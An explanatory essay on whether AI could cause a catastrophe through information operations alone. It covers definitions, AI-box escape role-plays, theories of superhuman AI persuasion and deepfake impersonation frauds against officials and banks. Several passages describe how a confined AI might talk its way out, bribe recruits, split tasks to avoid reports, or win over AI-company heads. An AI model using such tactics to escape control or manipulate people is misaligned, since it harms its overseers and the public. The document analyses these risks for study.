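# Could AI cause a catastrophe through information operations alone?

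## What would count as a catastrophe caused by information alone?

An information operation is a deliberate effort to change what people believe or do through messages, true or false. Armies, intelligence services, political movements and swindlers ran them long before computers existed. Artificial intelligence (AI) changes who can run them and at what scale. A language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more of it, can write to thousands of people and answer each one individually. Related programs can copy a particular person's voice or face.

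People disagree about whether such messages could kill millions of people if the AI controlled no weapons or hacked computers. Some writers on AI risk think words are enough. Others regard AI deception as a threat multiplier, which makes another danger more likely or worse but isn't sufficient by itself. Still others think the worry is overblown. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly about what "catastrophe" and "alone" mean.

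### Messages and influence

Synthetic media is voice, video, images or text that AI generates. A deepfake is synthetic media that imitates a real person or event, such as a video of a finance minister announcing a default that never happened. Much synthetic media deceives nobody, and people can deceive others without it, for example by putting a false date on a genuine photograph.

Persuasion means changing someone's belief or choice through communication, whether honest or not. Manipulation means influencing someone without their full awareness or understanding. Deception means causing someone to hold a false belief, whether by lying, forging or selecting true facts in a misleading way. These definitions closely follow the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), written with advice from experts nominated by more than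 30 countries and international organisations. The glossary's entry for deception adds that the false beliefs serve some goal. It doesn't mention consciousness, so it can apply to a program as well as a person.

The categories overlap. A forged letter manipulates its reader by deceiving them, flattery can manipulate someone without giving them a false belief, and a doctor who persuades a patient to stop smoking may do neither. Researchers disagree about where rational persuasion ends and manipulation begins, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. That boundary matters a great deal in ethics but less here, because a war kills as many people whether the general who started it was persuaded by honest argument or tricked.

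Persuasion experiments often report effects in percentage points, meaning the difference in average score on a 0–100 scale between people who saw a message and people who did not. If agreement with a statement averages 59 among people who read the message and 50 among those who did not, the effect is nine percentage points.

### How much harm makes a catastrophe

The usual starting point is the threshold Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) proposed in *Global Catastrophic Risks*. A disaster that causes 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses counts as a global catastrophe, even if some region of the world is unharmed, but one that causes 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage does not. Bostrom and Cirkovic deliberately left the range between these figures vague. By this measure, global catastrophes have happened many times, including the Black Death, the 1918 influenza pandemic and both world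 wars.

The Global Challenges Foundation uses a higher threshold of 10% of the world's population (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025, *Extinction of the human species*), which today means more than 800 million people, about eighty times the earlier figure. The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 gives no number and refers instead to events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization" at the global scale (quoted in Pielke, 2024, *Global Existential Risks*). *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) found 3,437 documents in a database search for the field's two main terms, and reports that definitions still vary. Here, catastrophe means harm on the scale of millions of deaths or more, which extends slightly into the range that Bostrom and Cirkovic left open.

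An existential catastrophe is far worse. It means human extinction, or a collapse or loss of control from which humanity never recovers. The American statute restricts "existential risk" to extinction, but most philosophers do not. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) explains why. A nuclear war or a pandemic might leave survivors at subsistence level and advanced civilisation might never return. A totalitarian regime might use advanced technology to take permanent control of the whole world. Humanity would survive either outcome, but analysts worry about them at least as much as about extinction because so much of the future's value would be lost.

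Human extinction is hard to cause. A disaster would have to kill virtually everyone in every environment people inhabit and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce, and human efforts to understand and respond to it would have to fail. ÓhÉigeartaigh judges that even a nuclear war would be unlikely to cause extinction directly. A forged message that started such a war could therefore cause an enormous catastrophe that is still not existential, so an argument that information operations could cause an enormous catastrophe does not show that they could cause an existential one.

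"Caused" needs a limit too. Greaves imagines someone helping a stranger across the road, which changes who is later born and leads, a century later, to a permanent dictatorship. To avoid calling that act an existential catastrophe, one might require the causal chain to be reasonably robust to small changes in the starting conditions, or at least predictable. Information operations need the same restriction. Every war involves messages, since orders are messages. If any message in a war's history counted as its cause, the claim that words can cause a catastrophe would be true but uninteresting. The claim worth examining is that a message could lead to mass harm by a foreseeable path, and that the harm would not have happened without it.

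### Strict and loose readings of "alone"

On the strict reading, the AI only produces messages or data. People, or systems that act on the data without checking it, do all the physical harm. The AI does not break into anything or control any machines. On the loose reading, it may also steal accounts, pay people or break codes, as long as it still works mainly through communication.

Phishing means using deceptive messages to trick people into revealing passwords or other sensitive data. An AI that sends such a message stays within the strict reading, but not if it then logs in with the stolen password. Bank transfers are also hard to classify. A transfer is only data, but it works by giving the recipient something they want, and its effect does not depend on what they believe. Bengio and colleagues mention that AI agents, systems that pursue goals and use tools with little human oversight,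 might order presents for their targets or blackmail them. Ordering presents falls under the loose reading. Blackmail can fit the strict one if the threat is only a message, but not if the AI stole the compromising material first.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) includes a story about human extinction that starts with information alone and moves beyond it within a few paragraphs. In the story's near future, the most capable AI systems are customarily kept in closed facilities and influence the outside world by giving instructions to willing employees. This fits the strict reading. So does the next step, in which a separate AI, built to make social media content, emails a robotics company and obtains a fleet of robots for a publicity stunt. That AI then sends a robot with a bag of cash to an employee of an AI company, who copies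 the source code of a more powerful system. The use of cash fits only the loose reading. By the time AI systems announce that they control the internet and many of the world's robots, the story fits neither reading.

Experiments on persuasion and deception bear directly on the strict reading. The loose reading also requires evidence about how well AI systems can break into computers. A scenario that needs a break-in at its decisive moment does little to support the view that words alone could cause a catastrophe.

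### Whose purpose the deception serves

A person may use an AI to deceive, or an AI may deceive in pursuit of goals that no person gave it. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin calls the danger misuse if human decisions are its main cause, and an accident if an AI clearly acts against its operators' decisions. Critch and Tsimerman distinguish five classes of cases by who intends to kill: a state, an institution, an individual or small group, the AI itself, or nobody.

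The message may look the same in all of these cases, but the remedies differ. A company that hosts an AI model can refuse a customer's request for a cloned voice or close the account. Neither step stops a system that chooses its own targets, so protection against it depends on how its developers trained it and how closely they monitor it. The unintended cases are not information operations, which are deliberate by definition. They still matter because language models sometimes state falsehoods as fact without anyone intending to mislead, and a reader who trusts such an error can do the same damage as one who trusts a lie.

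### From a message to mass harm

On the strict reading, a message can cause a catastrophe only if four things happen in order. In a hypothetical example, an AI phones a military commander in the cloned voice of the head of government and reports that an attack has begun.

1. The message reaches its target. The call has to get through to the commander, and most callers would not. For messages to the public the obstacle is money and attention: Bengio and colleagues observe that putting content in front of people often costs more than generating it.
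2. The target believes it. The voice, the wording and the story all have to fit what the commander already knows. Beliefs may also be harder to shift in life than in a laboratory, where being wrong costs a participant little.
3. The target acts before anyone checks. The commonest check is authentication, which means any test that a message comes from the person or institution it claims to come from, such as calling back on a known number. Authentication exposes a forger. It does not expose a real adviser whom an AI has already misled, and catching that error takes a second source for the claim itself.
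4. The act sets off a destructive capacity that people already hold. The AI supplies no explosive and no pathogen, so the scale of the harm depends on what the deceived person can set in motion.

The fourth step fails for all but a few people, such as those who control nuclear weapons, because nothing most people could do in an afternoon would kill millions. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a 2023 count of about 12,500 nuclear warheads, nearly nine in ten of them held by Russia and the United States. He also reports an estimate by Xia and colleagues that a nuclear war between those two countries could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine as smoke from burning cities dims the sunlight, and that one between India and Pakistan could kill more than two billion. These totals are contested, because Reisner and colleagues modelled less soot and milder effects.

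There are three routes through the chain. In the first, a deceived decision-maker gives or carries out a disastrous order. The most dangerous setting is nuclear command and control, meaning the people, procedures and equipment a state uses to detect an attack and to give or withhold nuclear orders. Decision-makers there are hard to reach and even harder to fool, but deceiving them could lead to harm within minutes.

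Misdirected science is slower. A fabricated result, a faulty method or a false assurance of safety leads researchers to unknowingly build or release something dangerous. They may have months to repeat the experiment and discover the error, so this route is most likely to fail at the third step.

If many people act on the same falsehood, for example by refusing a vaccine during a lethal pandemic or demanding a war, they could cause a catastrophe even if no one powerful is deceived. The false belief may spread suddenly or build up over years through many smaller deceptions. Martin puts the erosion of shared truth by misinformation in a class of scenarios he calls "Decay". He scores this class as highly plausible but only low to moderate in severity, because he sees no obvious path from most of it to existential catastrophe. He explains that his scores are intuitive. He adds that a likely but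 less severe scenario may still be a "risk factor" that raises the probability or severity of other disasters, which is the same as the threat-multiplier position.

### One attempt and a thousand

Nobody has measured how often a deceptive message would pass all four steps. Bostrom and Cirkovic point out that the data for statistical inference do not exist for many of the largest risks, so analysts have to rely on plausibility arguments, analogies and judgement. The numbers that follow are invented, and are meant only to illustrate what the argument depends on.

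Suppose a message has a one in ten chance of passing each of the four steps, given that it passed the step before. Its chance of passing all four is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. But AI makes it easy to try many times. If there are 1,000 independent attempts, the chance that all of them fail is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90.5%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 9.5%.

Suppose instead that every attempt has to get past the same check, such as a rule that no order of a certain kind takes effect until a second officer confirms it on a separate line. Say there is one chance in 1,000 that the rule has a flaw a forger can use, and that each attempt works one time in ten if the flaw exists and never otherwise. A single attempt still has one chance in 10,000, as before, but repeated attempts soon add little because the total chance of success can't exceed one in 1,000.

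| Number of attempts | Chance of at least one success, attempts independent | Chance of at least one success, all behind one shared check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.1% |

People dispute the assumption of independence because, if the check is sound, the thousandth forgery fails for the same reason as the first. In the assumption's favour, several nuclear-armed states and many laboratories exist, with different procedures and staff, so a flaw that one institution has fixed may remain in another. Attackers can also learn from failure, in which case later attempts are more likely to succeed than earlier ones and 9.5% is too low.

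However, attempts on one institution face the same procedures each time, and the first forgery discovered puts everyone else on guard. Copies of a single AI model are also likely to repeat the same telltale mistakes. The count of 1,000 should include only messages that might persuade someone with a destructive capacity to use it, and a million fake videos for the general public may include very few of those.

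The figure of one in 10,000 depends on the same assumption, because multiplying four separate chances of one in ten is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. Bengio and colleagues define defence in depth as several layers of independent safeguards, so that others remain when one fails. But a single weakness could defeat all the layers together. For example, a voice might be so familiar that the switchboard connects it, the commander believes it and nobody thinks to call back. The chance of success for one attempt would then rise towards one in ten. At that rate, seven independent attempts would give better than even odds of at least one success.

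## Why do some people think words could be enough?

People who think words could be enough expect a future AI to do far better than any human forger. They imagine a system that understands its listeners better than a con artist does and can hold thousands of conversations at once. Different writers have supplied different parts of the argument, which fit together like this:

1. Institutions run on messages. Armies, banks, laboratories and governments act when someone receives an order, a payment instruction, a result or a piece of advice.
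2. People already control every destructive capacity, so an AI would not have to build one.
3. An AI that was better than any human at persuasion could direct those people.
4. Such an AI could run as many copies, each working on a different person at the same time.

If all four premises hold, an AI could cause a catastrophe through messages alone. Few people deny that institutions depend on messages or that people control the world's weapons, though both points need qualifying. Most of the dispute is about how persuasive an AI could become, and whether using more copies of itself would help it or expose it.

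### Messages and the people who act on them

In 2023 the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that AI had hacked language, which he called the operating system of human civilisation. In his view, laws, money and religions exist because people tell one another about them, so a machine that masters language can influence all three.

However, being able to contact people does not give an outsider control over what they do. A bank clerk will not send a stranger ten million pounds just because the letter asking for it is well written. People follow orders mainly because of who gives them, so an outsider must either impersonate someone with authority or win over a person who has it.

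People might also hand authority to an AI openly. In Critch and Tsimerman's fictional story, companies whose employees take instructions from AI systems outperform companies led by humans, so people entrust more and more decisions to AI without scrutiny. An AI in that position would not need to be extraordinarily persuasive, because its staff would already be used to doing what it asked.

The premise about destructive capacity is true of existing weapons, but people usually share control of them. Persuading one officer is not enough if a second has to agree. Other destructive technologies do not exist yet, and an AI limited to messages would have to persuade someone to build them.

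*Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* (2018) gives a version of the argument in which the sender has no physical presence on Earth. Humans receive a message from space that contains an AI. They run it on a computer in a box on the moon, with remote-controlled fusion bombs ready to end the experiment. The researchers have to talk to the AI to gain anything from running it. It might offer them a cure for cancer in the form of blueprints for microscopic robots that nobody understands. It might also say that it is in terrible pain, and its keepers would still have feelings about that after work. The paper argues that nobody can rule out human error. This shows that a release is possible, but not how likely it is.

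### The AI-box role-plays

The best-known attempt to test whether an AI could talk its way out of confinement is a game devised in 2002 by Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. It was meant for people who wanted to keep a powerful AI in sealed hardware and were sure it could never persuade them to release it. One player plays the AI and the other plays the gatekeeper, and they talk by text for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper has not let the AI out by the end, the AI's player pays a small sum.

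The gatekeeper may refuse for any reason or none, and may drop out of character, but has to keep talking. The AI's player may lie but may not offer real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper has to choose to let the AI out, so tricking them into typing the words of release doesn't count. Afterwards neither player may reveal anything except the result, unless both agree. Yudkowsky wanted this secrecy to stop people from reading a transcript and concluding that they would have resisted.

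Eliezer Yudkowsky won both of the AI box games he played in 2002, against Nathan Russell for $10 and David McFadzean for $20. People then began to offer him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. In *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008), he reported that he had played three more games, won the first, lost the other two and stopped. Bloom and Multicore's *AI Boxing (Containment)* describes 26 games by Justin Corwin, who approached the players himself and set no time limit. A player known as Tuxedage described winning as the AI in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*; the other win in the title was as gatekeeper. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* (2024), the writer describes releasing a housemate called Ra, who was playing the AI, after about four hours.

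| Who played the AI | Games | Result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2002 | 2 | Released both times | Stakes of $10 and $20 |
| Yudkowsky, later | 3 | Released once, refused twice | Stakes in the thousands of dollars |
| Corwin | 26 | Released in many games but not all | No time limit |
| Tuxedage, 2013 | 4 | Released once, refused three times | $750 at stake in one of the refusals |
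| Ra, 2024 | 1 | Released | No money at stake |

Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Without transcripts, nobody else can tell whether the gatekeepers yielded to an argument that might work on a real guard. Sceptics in the discussion of the 2024 game suggested that some gatekeepers may have given in because they wanted the public to take AI risk seriously. An outsider did read the log of Tuxedage's win and confirmed that the players had kept to the rules, but this does not explain why the gatekeeper gave in.

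The players were also unusual. Most had volunteered, and many belonged to a small online community that prides itself on taking strange arguments seriously. Gatekeepers who lose may also be more likely to write about it. One commenter on the 2024 game had won easily as gatekeeper and wondered how many others had done the same without reporting it. Even if Yudkowsky's five opponents had been a random sample, three wins in five games would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 15% and 95%.

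Above all, every gatekeeper knew that the "AI" was a person and that nothing would escape. Yudkowsky did worse when his opponents had thousands of dollars to lose. The higher stakes may have made them harder to persuade, but five games are too few to tell. Two other gatekeepers offered to bet $10,000 against $1,000 that nobody could get them to release the AI.

The rules make the game easier for the AI player than a real escape in some ways and harder in others. The gatekeeper alone decides on the release and can't consult friends, whereas a real laboratory could require several people to agree. But a real guard would have to hold out for years against an AI cleverer than a human, and that AI could also get out by a trick or by persuading a night janitor who has a phone. The loser of the 2024 game argued that any win under such handicaps is at least weak evidence about a superintelligence,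 meaning an AI far more capable than any human.

That seems fair. The games are evidence against the claim that no words could persuade someone who has resolved to refuse, but they don't show how often words would succeed. Prisons are a rough comparison, as another commenter pointed out. Prisoners and guards talk every day and escapes are rare, though prisoners are not superintelligent.

The gatekeeper who lost to Tuxedage later decided that releasing the AI had been a mistake, and described having gone through a temporary phase of wanting to let it out. Persuasion that wears off within days is weak for most purposes, but it may be all an AI needs to get someone to do something irreversible.

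### How persuasive could a machine become?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this ability "social manipulation" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, explains that he lists it among six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. The AI could use it to escape human control, win support and encourage people to do what it wanted. The other five are improving its own intelligence, strategy, hacking, technological research and making money.

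Bostrom calls an ability a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI with this level of persuasive ability could, almost by definition, out-argue everyone who tried to warn its targets. But the definition does not show that such an AI is possible. Bostrom's takeover scenario also does not rely on talk alone, because the AI first improves itself and may develop all six superpowers before it acts openly. His account therefore gives more support to the view that persuasion would help an AI take over than to the view that persuasion would be enough.

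The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts that great intelligence would bring great power. Bostrom argues that a fairly small increase in brain size gave humans their dominance over other animals. In a review that *Superintelligence 8* quotes, Davis replies that a much larger increase came earlier in evolution and had no such effect. Bostrom also compares a supercomputer's relation to humans with a human's relation to a mouse. Davis asks what would follow if the relation were more like that of an elephant, which has a far larger brain than a mouse but does not govern mice.

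A defender can accept much of this. Several people in the reading group thought that humans owe their power more to language and accumulated culture than to raw intelligence. A language model has absorbed a great deal of that culture from human writing, so it may have what the elephant lacks. It would still need people to listen to it to have any influence.

Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, tried to define a highly persuasive AI with a test. A person is warned that they are about to meet an AI that may lie to them, manipulate them and show them fake videos. They then talk to its simulated avatar for as long as they like. The AI passes if the person has about an even chance of trusting it more than other sources of information for the next few days. Barnes also described two easier targets: a companion with as much influence as a charismatic, opinionated partner, and an assistant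 that people trust over their friends on questions they cannot check.

She gave the strongest version a 15% chance of being technically possible, and each of the others a 30% chance. These figures assume about $100 million of dedicated effort and cover only technology that arrives at least a year before AI that can plan strategically over long periods. She called them "very made-up numbers". Part of her reasoning was that persuasion is easy to practise. At $20 an hour, $100 million buys five million hours of people's time. That is enough for 30 million ten-minute conversations, and a developer could ask after each one whether the person's opinion had changed.

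Barnes also gave reasons to expect a limit on how persuasive an AI could be. Our ancestors had much to lose from being easy to manipulate, so evolution should have left few simple tricks that work on everyone. Past attempts at extreme manipulation, such as the American mind-control programme MKUltra, had little success. People's answers straight after a conversation are also a poor guide to what they will believe or do later, so an AI trained on those answers might not learn how to change people's beliefs or behaviour lastingly.

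She answered her own doubts by arguing that human persuaders have too little time. A political canvasser gets a few minutes with each voter, while a spouse gets years, and an AI companion could have influence more like a spouse's. No single conversation would have to change a belief permanently, as long as people came back before the effect wore off.

More recent experiments support both sides. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found that AI models were more persuasive than people who were paid to succeed, but that participants complied less once they had seen that the AI was unreliable. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that AI could raise belief in conspiracy theories and that later corrections reversed the effect. Rivals and sceptics do respond,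 and their responses help, but less so when the target acts within the hour or when the AI first persuades the target to distrust everyone else.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that even an AI only slightly more persuasive than humans could succeed if it chose the right people, and that the heads of AI companies are the obvious first choice. They tend to expect AI to turn out well, and like everyone else they are biased towards things they helped to create. The AI would only have to convince them that it was trustworthy, which makes the persuasion much easier. A chief executive who trusts an AI too much can give it more freedom and more computers, but several more steps would have to follow before millions of people died, and some of them would probably involve more than words.

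Barnes herself judged the danger from persuasion to be perhaps ten times smaller than the danger from powerful AI that pursues goals its developers never intended. But she suggested that about a quarter of catastrophes caused by such AI would involve society-wide persuasion. Martin, who is less willing to guess, thinks a permanent global dictatorship is unlikely but sets persuasion tools apart as "wild cards" that are hard to analyse.

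### More copies, more witnesses

Copies let an AI approach many people, but each person it approaches might report it. Suppose an AI contacts its targets one after another, and each has, to use invented numbers, a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing what the AI wants and a 1 in 100 chance of raising an alarm that ends the campaign. The chance that the AI succeeds before anyone reports it is *s*/(*s* + *r*), where *s* is the chance of success with each target and *r* is the chance of a report. Here that is 0.001/0.011, or about 9%. Having a million copies would barely change this, because an alarm would almost certainly stop the AI within a few hundred conversations.

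This is the arithmetic behind the common reply that large plots leak. The AI could get around it in two ways. It could contact everyone at once, before a warning can spread. With 1,000 simultaneous conversations, the chance of at least one success is about 63% if the targets respond independently. Or it could make its requests look so ordinary that people see nothing to report. If only one target in 1,000 raised an alarm, the chance of succeeding before an alarm would rise from 9% to 50%, even with one conversation at a time.

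Contacting many people at once and making requests that look ordinary both have limits. The trust people place in a companion takes time to build, so simultaneous contact suits a quick deception better than deep persuasion, unless the AI has spent months cultivating its targets in advance. Requests that look ordinary are usually for ordinary things. An AI can ask a thousand people to forward a document without alarming anyone, but an order to launch a missile is hard to disguise.

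### Recruiting, paying and pressuring people

An AI without a body needs someone to act for it, but that person doesn't have to share its goals or even know them. Bloom and Multicore list several ways a confined AI might try to persuade its keeper. It could promise enormous wealth and power, or say that it needs outside resources to cure all diseases. It could also predict a real disaster and claim afterward that it could have prevented the disaster if it had been free. This last approach might involve no lie, and the correct prediction would give the keeper a good reason to listen to the AI's next warning.

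All of these stay within the strict reading of "information alone", because a promise is only a message. Actual payment falls outside it but makes the AI's task much easier, since people do odd jobs for strangers every day and need only be persuaded that the money will arrive. The AI-box games don't test the effect of payment, because their rules forbid real bribes. Money can also be combined with pressure. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, the employee who receives a bag of cash acts partly out of fear of the consequences of refusing, although the robot that delivers it makes only a slight threat.

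Recruits can also take the money and do nothing, ask what the job is for, or go to the police. A careful AI would split a dangerous task into pieces that each look harmless, so that a courier carries a sealed parcel and a technician follows a protocol without either knowing about the other. Splitting the work helps hide the plan, but it leaves the AI dependent on strangers who can't correct mistakes in a plan they don't understand. The AI would also still need the means to cause destruction, and the people who control those means are harder to hire than couriers.

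## Can AI impersonate officials well enough to fool other officials?

AI has made it easier for an outsider to pose as someone with authority. Since 2019, criminals have used cloned voices and false faces to pose as chief executives, lawyers and heads of government, obtaining sums from a few hundred thousand dollars to more than $100 million. Impostors have also talked to a US senator and left messages for foreign ministers. In the public cases, the impostors wanted money, information or access to other people, and none got an official to use force.

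### How the copies work

A voice-cloning program starts from a recording of the person. An encoder turns the recording into a list of numbers that describes what makes the voice distinctive. A second part combines those numbers with a written text to work out how the person would sound reading it, and a third part turns the result into audible speech. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) describes systems that need only a few seconds of recorded speech, and most senior officials have hours of it online.

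A related method, voice conversion, changes a speaker's voice but keeps their words. If the program is fast enough, an impostor can use it to hold a conversation in someone else's voice.

Both methods leave faults. Sun and colleagues explain that programs trained to minimize their average error tend to drift towards an average voice and lose some of what is distinctive about one person's. The programs may also get an accent right on common words but wrong on rare ones. A close colleague might notice these faults, though less easily over a bad phone line.

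To replace a face in a live video call, a program finds the impostor's face in each frame and measures its angle and expression. It then draws the impersonated person's face with the same angle and expression and blends it into the picture. Because the false face follows the impostor's movements, it can nod, laugh and otherwise react to what others say, which a recorded video can't do.

*Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) describes video-call impersonations that need only one public photo and run on consumer hardware. The fake image may break up when the impostor turns to an unusual angle or puts something in front of the face. In 108 live sessions with both genuine callers and impostors, the study tested whether asking callers to make random gestures would expose these errors. Some kinds of gesture made the fakes easier to detect, but others helped little or not at all.

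Copying a writing style takes less machinery. A language model writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a text, so if the text includes a minister's letters, the most likely continuation has similar greetings, sentence lengths and favourite phrases. The model can't supply private facts missing from its samples, such as what two ministers agreed over dinner, and it may invent them. But a twenty-word message asking someone to move to another app contains few facts and very little style to get wrong. Text also gives readers fewer clues. Sun and colleagues summarise an experiment in which people were worse at telling real political speeches from fake ones when they had only a transcript than when they could hear or see the speaker.

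### Telling real from fake

Someone who answers the phone has to judge whether the voice is human and whether it belongs to the person the caller claims to be.

People are poor at telling whether a voice is human. In the studies that Sun and colleagues review, listeners spotted about 73% of fake speech clips in 2023, and in 2025 they were right about 60% of the time when asked whether a voice was AI-generated. Guessing would give 50%. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 22 people the openings of 16 scam calls, half of them AI-generated, and the listeners were right only 37.5% of the time. The majority was wrong about six of the eight AI clips and five of the eight human clips.

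These three figures come from different voices and tasks, so they don't establish a steady decline. The last one is also strange, because people who hear no difference should still get about half the answers right by guessing. The human clips came from only two speakers, who read hesitations such as "um" from a script and may have sounded less natural than people who hesitate spontaneously. Bhatti and colleagues also used generic AI voices rather than copies of particular people's voices.

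*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) is a much larger test of whether a clone sounds like the right person. In it, 1,290 listeners compared pairs of recordings from 100 American public figures and said whether the same person was speaking in both.

| Second recording in the pair | Listeners who said "same person" |
|---|---|
| Same person, another part of the same recording | 91% |
| Same person, a different recording | 69% |
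| AI clone of the same person | 59% |
| AI clone of a different person | 27% |
| Different person, real recording | 26% |

Listeners matched clones to the real speaker almost as often as they matched genuine recordings, partly because people are bad at matching genuine recordings. They also sometimes answered "same" when the voices belonged to different people. Compared with that error rate, "same" answers were 43 percentage points more common for genuine recordings of the right speaker and 32 points more common for clones. By this rough measure, a clone kept about three-quarters of what listeners use to identify a voice. Some clones convinced every listener who heard them and others convinced none, but an impostor needs only one good clone.

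In about 78% of the trials, the listeners did not recognise the public figure they were hearing. A minister would recognise a colleague who called, and earlier research that Tang and Groh cite found that people are considerably better at matching voices they know. However, familiarity didn't protect the 24 participants in *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), who watched real and fake videos. They identified only 23% of the fakes of well-known people, and did better on fakes of less familiar people. They also wrongly rejected about 28% of the genuine videos of unfamiliar people, but under 10% of those of familiar people. Recognising a face seems to have made them more trusting whether or not the video was real. But knowing a celebrity from the screen is different from working with someone for years, and a foreign minister who has met his American counterpart a few times is somewhere in between.

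Viewers did better in other video tests. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), they correctly identified 282 of 390 deepfakes (72%) and 308 of 390 real videos (79%), and were equally confident about both. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), 87 people were right 60% of the time, but the clips showed historical scenes, film material and nature, and didn't involve impersonation.

People in these tests knew that some of the material was fake, and their only task was to find it. An official at work is not expecting a forgery. But the official can ask questions and knows what the real person would probably want, whereas the viewers in *DF26* (2026), for example, saw muted five-second clips.

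Even the better scores would provide little defence because genuine calls are so much more common than fake ones. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that an official receives 10,000 genuine video calls for every fake one, and judges them as well as the viewers who caught 72% of the deepfakes but also took 21% of the real videos for fakes. The official would suspect about 2,100 genuine callers and still have a 28% chance of missing the impostor. Nobody could work like that for long, and an official who learned to ignore these suspicions would also ignore the correct one.

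Warning labels are one attempt to help people spot AI-generated content. Bengio and colleagues report a study in which labels raised people's detection of AI-generated videos from 10.7% to 21.6%, which means people still missed nearly four in five. Labels can also be easy to miss. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), an audit of social media platforms, found that only 60% of the AI labels on Instagram were directly visible to users, while the others appeared only in the post's description. These labels are for public posts, and a phone call or private message normally arrives without one.

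### Approaches to officials

In September 2024 Ben Cardin, then chair of the US Senate's foreign relations committee, took a video call with someone who looked and sounded like Dmytro Kuleba, who had until recently been Ukraine's foreign minister. Someone had arranged the call by email, using Kuleba's name. The caller asked politically charged questions about the coming American election and pressed Cardin to say whether he supported firing long-range missiles into Russia, apparently to get quotable or useful answers. The face and voice were convincing at first, but the questions seemed out of character for Kuleba, so Cardin ended the call. The State Department confirmed that the caller was not Kuleba.

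In May 2025 the FBI warned of a broader campaign, in which people posing as senior US officials had been sending text messages and AI-generated voice messages since April. Many of the recipients were current or former senior officials or their contacts. The senders built rapport and then suggested moving to a different messaging platform. In some cases they sent a malicious link for the move, which gave them access to the recipient's account. The FBI pointed out that they could then use an official's account to target other officials, who would trust it.

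Much of the campaign did not require breaking into accounts, which would go beyond a strict reading of "information alone". CyberScoop's *FBI says ‘ongoing’ deepfake impersonation of U.S. gov officials* covers the FBI's December 2025 update, which moved the start of the activity back to 2023. The impostor would discuss a subject the target knew well, then offer a meeting with President Trump or suggest a seat on a company's board. The offer gave the impostor an excuse to ask for a passport photo for "vetting". Impostors also asked for introductions, money or a copy of the target's contact list, which they could use to write to the target's acquaintances in the target's name. The FBI's description of these later messages implies that some targets did hand over their contacts.

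Two members of the Trump administration are among the people impostors have imitated. *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio* (Lee, 2025) reports that elected officials and business executives received texts and calls from someone posing as Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff. Some of them heard a voice that sounded like hers and may have been AI-generated. The impostor seemed to have obtained the contacts from her personal phone, but the calls did not come from her number.

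The second was Marco Rubio, the secretary of state. In mid-June 2025 someone using an AI-generated copy of his voice contacted three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress through the messaging app Signal, according to a diplomatic cable described in Reuters' *Rubio impersonator using AI contacted foreign ministers, cable says*. The impostor left voicemails for at least two of them and texted another an invitation to talk on Signal. The State Department sent the cable to all its embassies and consulates on 3 July.

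One US official told Lee that the hoaxes had failed and were "not very sophisticated". In the cable, the department warned that information shared with outsiders could be exposed if the people contacted were compromised, which suggests that it was more worried about access and secrets than money. Still, someone with no official standing got messages to three foreign ministers, whom most ambassadors need an appointment to see.

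### Frauds in officials' names

Judging by the cases made public, impostors have had more success with business people than with ministers. Sun and colleagues recount that as early as 2019, a British energy company transferred $243,000 after a call in which AI imitated the head of its parent company. In the best-known later case, which *Not All Challenges Are Equal* mentions, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong transferred $25 million in early 2024 after a video call with a fake chief financial officer. The employee had doubted the first message, which asked for a secret transaction, but the video call removed the doubt. The fraud came to light when the employee checked with head office.

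A larger loss followed in February 2026 at Fideuram, the private banking arm of Italy's biggest lender, Intesa Sanpaolo. According to Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026), Fideuram's chairman received a WhatsApp message, seemingly from Intesa's chief executive, asking for urgent help with an overseas transaction. A caller using the cloned voice of a senior lawyer then confirmed the instruction. The chairman had his finance department send €95 million abroad, mainly to China and Hong Kong. Fideuram soon noticed irregularities in the transfers and alerted banks and authorities in several countries, which recovered roughly €53 million.

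The bank chairman is in some ways a good stand-in for a senior official, because he had long experience, a staff, and good reason to expect fraud. He acted only after a second person appeared to confirm the request, which a careful person might think sufficient, but the same criminals had sent both messages.

Some fraudsters impersonate government officials. In 2025 criminals imitated the voice of an Italian minister and persuaded the businessman Massimo Moratti to send nearly €1 million overseas, though he later got it back. *Southeast Asia's scammers' new disguise?* (Beltran, 2026) describes a fraud in Singapore in which a man received a WhatsApp message from a supposed secretary to the cabinet, inviting him to a private meeting. On the Zoom call he saw fake versions of Prime Minister Lawrence Wong, a cabinet minister, the president and foreign dignitaries discussing funding connected with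 the Strait of Hormuz. The fake Wong thanked him for attending. A fake lawyer then took over, and the victim lost S$4.9 million (US$3.8 million).

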